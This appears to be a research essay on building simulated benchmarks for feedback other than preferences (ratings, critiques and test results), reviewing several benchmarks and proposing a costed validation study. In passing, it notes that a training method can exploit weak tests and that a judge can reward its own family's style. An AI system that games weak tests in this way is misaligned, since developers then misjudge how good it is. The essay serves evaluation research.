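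The AlpacaFarm paper notes that other methods could learn from natural language, numeric ratings or execution traces, and suggests extending the framework to these signals in future work. It cites eight papers for language, two for ratings and one for traces. The paper cited for traces, by Chen and colleagues, is also one of the eight cited for language. The execution feedback in that study was mainly pass or fail, so the AlpacaFarm paper gives no example of training on step-by-step traces.

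## Extending simulated benchmarks to the other signals

AlpacaFarm gives useful results partly because its simulated annotators disagree about as much as people do. A simulator for ratings or critiques also has to imitate human error, but those errors are more varied than a flipped label. The benchmarks below supply useful parts for such a simulator, but none has shown that a method that performs best with simulated ratings or critiques also performs best with human ones.

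### Simulating ratings

Annotators differ in how lenient they are, how widely they spread their ratings, and which scores they avoid. On a scale from 0 to 4, a simple simulator could use

$$s_{ij} = 2 + a_j(q_i - 2) + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

and round the result to the nearest score on the scale. This is the earlier formula for lenient and harsh annotators, with quality $q_i$, leniency $b_j$ and noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$, plus a new term $a_j$ for the spread of annotator $j$'s ratings. Suppose Ana has a leniency of 0.5 and a spread of 1, while Ben has a leniency of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Ignoring noise, Ana gives answers of quality 3.6 and 0.4 a 4 and a 1, and Ben gives them a 2 and a 1. Correcting for leniency would not close this gap, because Ana sees a difference of three points where Ben sees one.

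A simulator can match the overall distribution of human ratings and still misrepresent how annotators differ. Suppose human ratings have a variance of 1.8, of which 1.0 comes from the answers, 0.2 from differences in leniency and 0.6 from noise. A simulator without leniency could reach the same total with 1.0 from the answers and 0.8 from noise. When one person rates two answers, their leniency cancels out of the difference, leaving an error variance of 1.2. In the simulator, it would be 1.6. Simulated experiments would therefore understate the benefit of having each annotator rate both answers to a prompt, a sensible practice used for HelpSteer2.

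Researchers could estimate the leniency, spread and noise from a few hundred answers that several people have rated. A language model would then supply the quality of each new answer, and the formula would turn it into ratings. Researchers should compare the simulated ratings with real ones, using other answers and other annotators, on how often each score appears, each annotator's average and spread, and how often two answers to a prompt tie. If a simulator of HelpSteer2 produced ties in only 10% of pairs, instead of the real 27%, it would make ratings look more informative than they are.

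### Simulating critiques

A critic can miss a fault, invent one, or describe a real one too vaguely to help. Suppose 100 people and 100 runs of a strong language model comment on answer B, the version of `largest` that fails on lists of negative numbers. The counts below are invented:

| Comment on answer B | People | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Names the failure on negative numbers | 35 | 97 |
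| Says only that it may not work for every list | 15 | 2 |
| Discusses only style | 20 | 1 |
| Reports a bug that isn't there | 5 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 25 | 0 |

A method trained on the model's comments would get nearly three times as many useful comments as one trained on people's. AlpacaFarm makes its annotators less reliable by flipping labels, but a critique has no opposite. Deleting critiques at random doesn't work either. If people notice 90% of obvious bugs and 35% of subtle ones, a simulator that notices 62.5% of both has the right average, but it would make training on critiques look much better at fixing subtle bugs than it would be with human critics.

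A more realistic simulator might work in four steps:

1. A strong model lists every fault in the answer.
2. The simulator keeps each fault with the probability that people notice faults of that kind.
3. It sometimes adds an invented fault, at the human rate.
4. A model writes the comment, with a level of detail drawn from human examples.

The probabilities have to come from human critiques. Five people could critique each of 200 answers with known faults, such as the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted. At five minutes a critique and $21 an hour, that would cost $1,750. One check is to compare how often human and simulated critics notice each kind of fault in new answers. A second check is to give both sets of critiques to the same reviser. If the reviser repairs 60% of the answers with human critiques and 85% with simulated ones, the simulated critics are too helpful.

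A simulator may need different probabilities at different stages of training. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists six influences on the quality of human feedback: its type, the task, the stage of training, and the annotator's personality, knowledge and effort. The stage of training matters because a policy's mistakes are obvious at first but become subtler as it trains, so people miss them more often. A simulator with a fixed miss rate would probably miss too many mistakes early in training and too few later.

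RLHF-Blender is an interface for studying such effects. Annotators rate an agent's behavior with a slider, rank examples by dragging them into order, or correct and demonstrate actions, and the software stores all this feedback in a common format. The interface is for agents that act in an environment, so a study of chat answers would need a different display. The argument for basing a model of human feedback on measurements of people instead of convenient assumptions applies to both settings.

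### Realistic tests

A benchmark can produce execution feedback by running the program, so it doesn't need to simulate a person. It still needs requests like those users make and tests like those developers have. A benchmark with very thorough tests would overstate the value of pass/fail results for a team whose own tests are patchy.

To check this, researchers can collect wrong programs from the model they plan to train and count how many pass the tests. If 5% pass the benchmark's tests and 25% pass the tests in a sample of real projects, the benchmark's reward is more accurate than the one a developer would get. Removing benchmark tests at random would narrow the gap, but the remaining tests probably wouldn't resemble those developers write, which tend to cover ordinary inputs and miss unusual ones. For `largest`, removing the tests with negative numbers would be more realistic.

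The tests that score the final model must be separate from those used in training and as complete as possible. Otherwise, a method that exploits weak tests will look like a success. The sandbox should also reproduce ordinary failures such as timeouts and missing libraries, because these produce many of the error messages that a model learns from.

### Six kinds of feedback for simulated robots and cars

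*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) already compares several simulated signals in training, though not for language models. The researchers used ten reinforcement-learning environments: six with simulated bodies that learn to walk or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with cars in traffic. Each environment has a known reward, such as distance covered, which they used to generate feedback and then hid from the agent during training.

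They recorded 10,000 short clips, each up to 50 steps long, from agents at different stages of training. They then generated six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Divides the range of total rewards into ten equal bands |
| Comparison | Prefers the clip with more reward, and skips pairs that are nearly equal |
| Correction | Has expert agents replay the clip from the same start, and keeps the best attempt if it beats the original |
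| Demonstration | Uses the expert's attempt by itself |
| Description | Groups similar moments and gives each group its average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | Prefers the group with more reward |

The "descriptions" are numbers attached to groups of moments, so the study contains no written critiques. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, using squared error for ratings and descriptions and the Bradley-Terry model for the rest. For demonstrations, the reward model learned to score the expert's behavior higher than random behavior. The researchers then trained a new agent on each reward model's scores.

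No kind of feedback worked best in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. In three environments, some agents matched the experts. Ordinary comparisons had no consistent advantage, which is mild evidence against treating them as the default.

Descriptions performed strongly partly because of the simulation. A description gives the reward model the approximate reward for a particular moment, while a rating compresses up to 50 moments into one of ten scores. The study also used about 10,000 examples of every signal, regardless of how much effort each would take. A person can rate a clip quickly but would struggle to assign a number to each of thousands of groups of joint angles, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect.

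### Adding noise

To imitate human error, they added random noise to the underlying rewards or scores. The noise reverses the order of two clips more often when their rewards are similar, which is more realistic than AlpacaFarm's method of flipping every preference with the same probability. They note that this may still underestimate human error, since people also misclick or misunderstand the task even when the difference is large.

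For ratings, the noise comes from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of the scale. If its standard deviation is 5 points before the cutoff, the rating of a clip that deserves a 10 can only move down, and it averages about 6.6. A clip that deserves a 1 averages about 4.4. The noise therefore shrinks a gap of nine points to about two, as if annotators were avoiding extreme scores. The main experiments don't simulate annotators who are consistently lenient or harsh, as Ana and Ben are.

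Noise generally made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy fell most with ratings and comparisons and least with descriptions. The effect on the trained agents was less consistent, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise stops the reward model from relying too heavily on tiny differences between clips.

A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the agent trained with it would perform. Agents controlling the simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward, while agents controlling the four-legged "ant" were mediocre even though the correlation was high. If the same is true of language models, checking simulated ratings one by one won't be enough, and researchers will have to train policies and compare the results.

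The study also averaged the reward models from all six kinds of feedback. The averaged model matched the best single signal for one running robot, but did no better than the average single signal for one of the walkers. Combining signals may be worthwhile, but this experiment doesn't show when it is.

The paper reports no human feedback and leaves language models to future work. A benchmark like AlpacaFarm for other signals could reuse its design, which generates every signal from one hidden standard, degrades them all in comparable ways, and trains an agent on each. Essays have no measure equivalent to distance covered, so a language benchmark would need a panel of people or a trusted judge to supply the hidden standard.

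### LLF-Bench: feedback from templates

Two other benchmarks simulate written comments. They measure how well a model responds to feedback during a task, but not what it has learned once the feedback is gone.

Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, built eight sets of problems, including writing poems with a fixed number of syllables, recommending films, finding a room with treasure and moving a robot arm. A program writes the feedback from templates, using what it knows about the right solution. There are five kinds, which for answer B might read:

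| Kind of feedback | Example for answer B |
|---|---|
| Current performance | "You passed one of two tests." |
| What was right | "Comparing each number with `best` was correct." |
| What was wrong | "Starting from 0 was a mistake, because every number can be negative." |
| What to do next | "Start from the first element." |
| What to avoid next | "Don't start from a fixed number." |

Researchers can switch each kind of feedback on or off, so they can compare a bare verdict with an explanation or a suggestion on the same problem. Each instruction and kind of feedback has roughly 4 to 20 phrasings, so an agent can't succeed by learning just one. Some environments also change between runs, for example by connecting the rooms differently. The environment calculates a numeric reward for evaluation, but the agent isn't supposed to see it.

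With some extra work, LLF-Bench could test training too. It has a setting with no feedback, so a researcher could train a model with comments and test it without them. The comments are too reliable to stand in for people's, because the program that generates them has the answer and doesn't miss mistakes. Cheng and colleagues took their categories from research on education, which is a reasonable basis for variety, but matching human critics would require measuring what people write about these tasks.

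### ConvCodeWorld: novices and experts

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) simulates programming conversations on 1,140 Python problems. A model writes a program, receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The feedback always includes compiler messages, combined with one of three levels of test results (none, partial or complete) and one of three levels of comment (none, novice or expert), which gives nine settings.

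GPT-4o writes the comments. As a novice, it mostly puts the compiler messages and test results into words. As an expert, it compares the program with a correct reference solution and explains what to change. These are some of the results, as shares of problems solved by the end:

| Model | No feedback | Complete test results | Test results and novice | Expert, no test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
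| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 40.0% | 51.8% | 80.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 61.7% |

Novice comments helped the small models more than GPT-4o, which could already use the raw test results. Without test results, the comments made no difference to GPT-4o because the simulated novice had almost nothing to restate. A real novice would do better, because someone who can't program can still see that `largest` returned 0 for a list that doesn't contain 0.

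The benchmark includes two models that other researchers had trained to repair code from test results and novice-style comments. With that kind of feedback, the smaller one solved 50.4% of problems, while its base model solved 48.2%. With expert comments alone, it solved 79.1% and the base model solved 82.8%. A method tuned to one simulator's way of commenting may therefore do worse with another's, which is a good reason to vary the simulated critics and include human comments in the final test.

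Han and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that uses stored conversations. Each model continues from programs that CodeLlama 7B wrote and the comments GPT-4o made on them. Rankings from the two versions correlate at 0.82 to 0.99. The correlations show that the stored version can replace the live one, but not that GPT-4o's comments resemble human ones. The stored version is also unsuitable for online training, which needs comments on the policy's own mistakes.

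The 2026 experiments by Ye and Benton are closer to an AlpacaFarm for critiques, because they train policies on simulated expert feedback. However, they add no human error to that feedback, so we don't yet know whether the same methods would work with people.

### Text has no majority vote

AlpacaFarm checks a simulated vote against the majority of three people. Suppose three people comment on answer B, and two ask for clearer variable names while the third says that it fails on negative numbers. A majority vote on each fault would keep the comment about variable names and discard the bug report.

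The simulator should reproduce how often people mention each fault, including the rare observations that justify paying an expert. If one person in three notices a bug, about a third of simulated critics should notice it. Five comments on one answer give only a rough estimate of that share, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to pool answers with similar faults, and the result depends on how they define "similar".

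They should also measure how much critics differ from each other. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of faults in two comments on the same answer, their overlap is

$$\frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

Suppose one comment mentions the bug and the variable names, and another mentions the bug and a missing explanation. They share one fault out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. If pairs of people average 0.3 and pairs of simulated critics average 0.8, the simulator is too consistent. In AlpacaFarm, a single GPT-4 judge was also too consistent, which hid over-optimization.

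Someone still has to turn each comment into a list of faults and decide when different wordings describe the same fault. For answer B, "starts from the wrong value" and "fails on negative numbers" do. A model that makes these decisions will get some of them wrong, and its errors may favor comments written in its own style, so people should check a sample.

### When the critic gives away the answer

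These four comments on answer B are all accurate:

- "This fails on some lists."
- "This fails when every number is negative."
- "Start from the first element instead of 0."
- "Set `best` to `nums[0]`, loop over the rest, and keep the larger number each time."

The last comment contains the whole solution. A model trained on thousands of such comments may improve because it is copying the critic's programs as described in them. This is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's answers. Distillation can be very effective, but improvement from it doesn't show that the method would work with human critics.

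ConvCodeWorld's results suggest how large the effect can be. GPT-4o solved 67.6% of the problems when given ten rounds and complete test results. Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.9% when given expert comments that GPT-4o had written with the reference solution in view. Because the smaller model outperformed GPT-4o, much of the extra information in the comments must have come from the reference solution. Expert comments also reduced the gap between the two models from 19.4 points without feedback to 1.4.

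Han and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was good at not revealing the reference code, and they checked its comments for leaks. Such a check can rule out copied code, but a comment can still describe the whole solution without quoting any of the code.

Simulated critiques can suggest repairs, since human experts do too, but they should reveal only about as much of the solution as human critiques do. One way to measure this is to give a model the request and a critique, without the answer being critiqued. If human critiques raise its success rate by 5 points and simulated ones raise it by 30, the simulated critiques contain too much of the solution. Hiding the reference solution from the critic helps, but a strong critic can often solve the task without it, so researchers may also have to use a weaker critic or remove some of the suggested repairs.

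### When the judge shares the critic's tastes

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred answers from the model they were based on. Dubois and colleagues controlled for this by using the same training data for every method. Controlling for it is harder with critiques, because they can convey the critic's preferences in detail. If the critic keeps asking for a short summary at the end, the policy will learn to write one, and a judge based on the same model as the critic will probably reward it.

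A useful check is to train two policies on critiques from different model families and have both families judge them. These win rates are invented:

| Policy's critic | Judge from family X | Judge from family Y | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family X | 62% | 54% | 53% |
| Family Y | 54% | 61% | 53% |

Each judge gives a higher score to the policy trained with its own family's critic, while people show no preference between the policies. An experiment with only family X would have yielded 62%, nine points higher than people would rate the same policy.

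Using a judge from another model family is therefore sensible, but it can't remove biases that the families share, such as a bias toward long answers. Hidden tests can check code without relying on anyone's preferences. For essays and advice, people have to judge at least the final comparison.

### Comparing signals at equal cost

Dubois and colleagues paid their annotators a median of $21 an hour. If the whole $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons went on wages at that rate, it bought about 143 hours, or 51 seconds per pair. The number of labels that a budget buys is

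$$n = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{hourly wage} \times \text{hours per label}}$$

Apart from the first row, the times below are assumptions:

| Signal | Time per item | What $3,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | 51 seconds | 10,000 pairs |
| Rating of one answer | 30 seconds | About 17,100 ratings |
| Critique of one answer | 5 minutes | About 1,710 critiques |
| Longer critique of one answer | 10 minutes | About 860 critiques |
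| Tests for a new programming task | 15 minutes | Tests for about 570 tasks |

A critique that takes five minutes has to be worth almost six comparisons to justify its price. If critiques require a programmer at $60 an hour and comparisons don't, the budget covers only 600 critiques, and each one has to be worth about 17 comparisons. Tests also take time to write, but the developer can then run them on any number of attempts.

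An experiment with 10,000 examples of each signal would give critiques a large and unrealistic advantage. Simulated prices cause the same problem, because a language model writes a comment for perhaps a few cents, which makes critiques look almost free. The benchmark should therefore charge every simulated label at the human price. Since the assumed times decide the comparison, a small study should measure them first. RLHF-Blender can store a timestamp with each piece of feedback, which makes this easy for several signals at once.

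The cost should also include the labels that researchers use for checking. In their experiments with prompted reward models, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert gradings after every 50 training steps to see whether quality had started to fall. If each took a person five minutes, one check would cost $175, and ten checks over 500 steps would use $1,750 of the $3,000. Asking for a rating instead of a critique would reduce the cost of each check to about $18.

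Results at one budget may not hold at another. ILF, for example, made summaries worse with 100 critiques and better with 5,000. A benchmark should therefore compare the signals at two or more budgets and show where their ranking changes, if it does.

### An illustrative validation study

The following plan is only an illustration. Like AlpacaFarm's validation, it compares how methods rank when trained on simulated feedback with how they rank when trained on human feedback. It uses programming requests, because all four signals apply to them and hidden tests can check the judges.

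| Signal | Methods | Human data at $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | DPO; Bradley-Terry reward model with PPO | 30,000 pairs |
| Ratings | Fine-tuning on top-rated answers; KTO; regression reward model with PPO | About 51,400 ratings |
| Critiques | ILF; preferring revisions to originals; reward model fine-tuned on critiques, with PPO | About 5,140 critiques |
| Execution | GRPO with a reward for passing; SDPO with error messages | Tests for about 1,710 tasks |

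The researchers also train every method on a random third of the data to show the results at $3,000. The larger budget is necessary because 1,710 critiques would be too few for a fair test of the reward model. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 critiques.

Critiques need extra controls to show where any improvement comes from. These use the method that prefers revisions, except for the last, which is plain fine-tuning:

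| Control | Training data | Meaning if it does as well as the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled critiques | Revisions written with a critique of a different answer | The content of the critiques didn't matter |
| Scores only | Revisions written with the critic's overall score and no text | The text added nothing to the verdict |
| The critic's own answers | Answers that the critic writes to the same requests | Copying the critic works as well as learning from its comments |

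Each control needs a simulated and a human version, and should have the same budget as the full method. The human version of the last control is expensive because annotators write their own programs. Critics can add a score to their comment in a few seconds.

Human labels for the four signals would cost $36,000, and the annotators' own programs would cost another $9,000. Ten methods at two budgets, three controls and the starting model make 24 models for people to judge. At AlpacaFarm's cost of $242 per model, judging them would add about $5,800, bringing the total to roughly $51,000 before computing costs. Programmers would probably cost more than $21 an hour, so the real total would be higher.

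The researchers should decide in advance what counts as success, and I would require two things. First, when human evaluators score two methods at least 5 points apart, the simulator should rank them in the same order. Smaller gaps are too noisy to count. With AlpacaFarm's standard error of 1.7 points per model, a true gap of 2 points would come out reversed about a fifth of the time. Second, if the full critique method clearly beats a control with human data, it should also beat that control in simulation. If it doesn't clearly win with human data, it shouldn't clearly win in simulation either.

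A high correlation across all ten methods would not be enough to validate the simulator, so the researchers should also compare the order of methods within each signal. If both execution methods beat everything else on programming requests, a simulator could reproduce that result and still be useless for choosing between two ways of training on critiques. The four signals have two, three, three and two methods, so random guessing would get every order right only 1 time in 144.

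The study may well validate one signal and not another. Ratings seem easier to validate, because researchers can fit the simulator's numerical errors to human data. If critiques beat preferences in simulation but not with people, researchers should first check whether the simulated critic gave away the answers. If the policy trained on the critic's own programs does as well as the one trained on its critiques, leaked answers probably explain the gap, and researchers should weaken the critic before using it to compare methods again.
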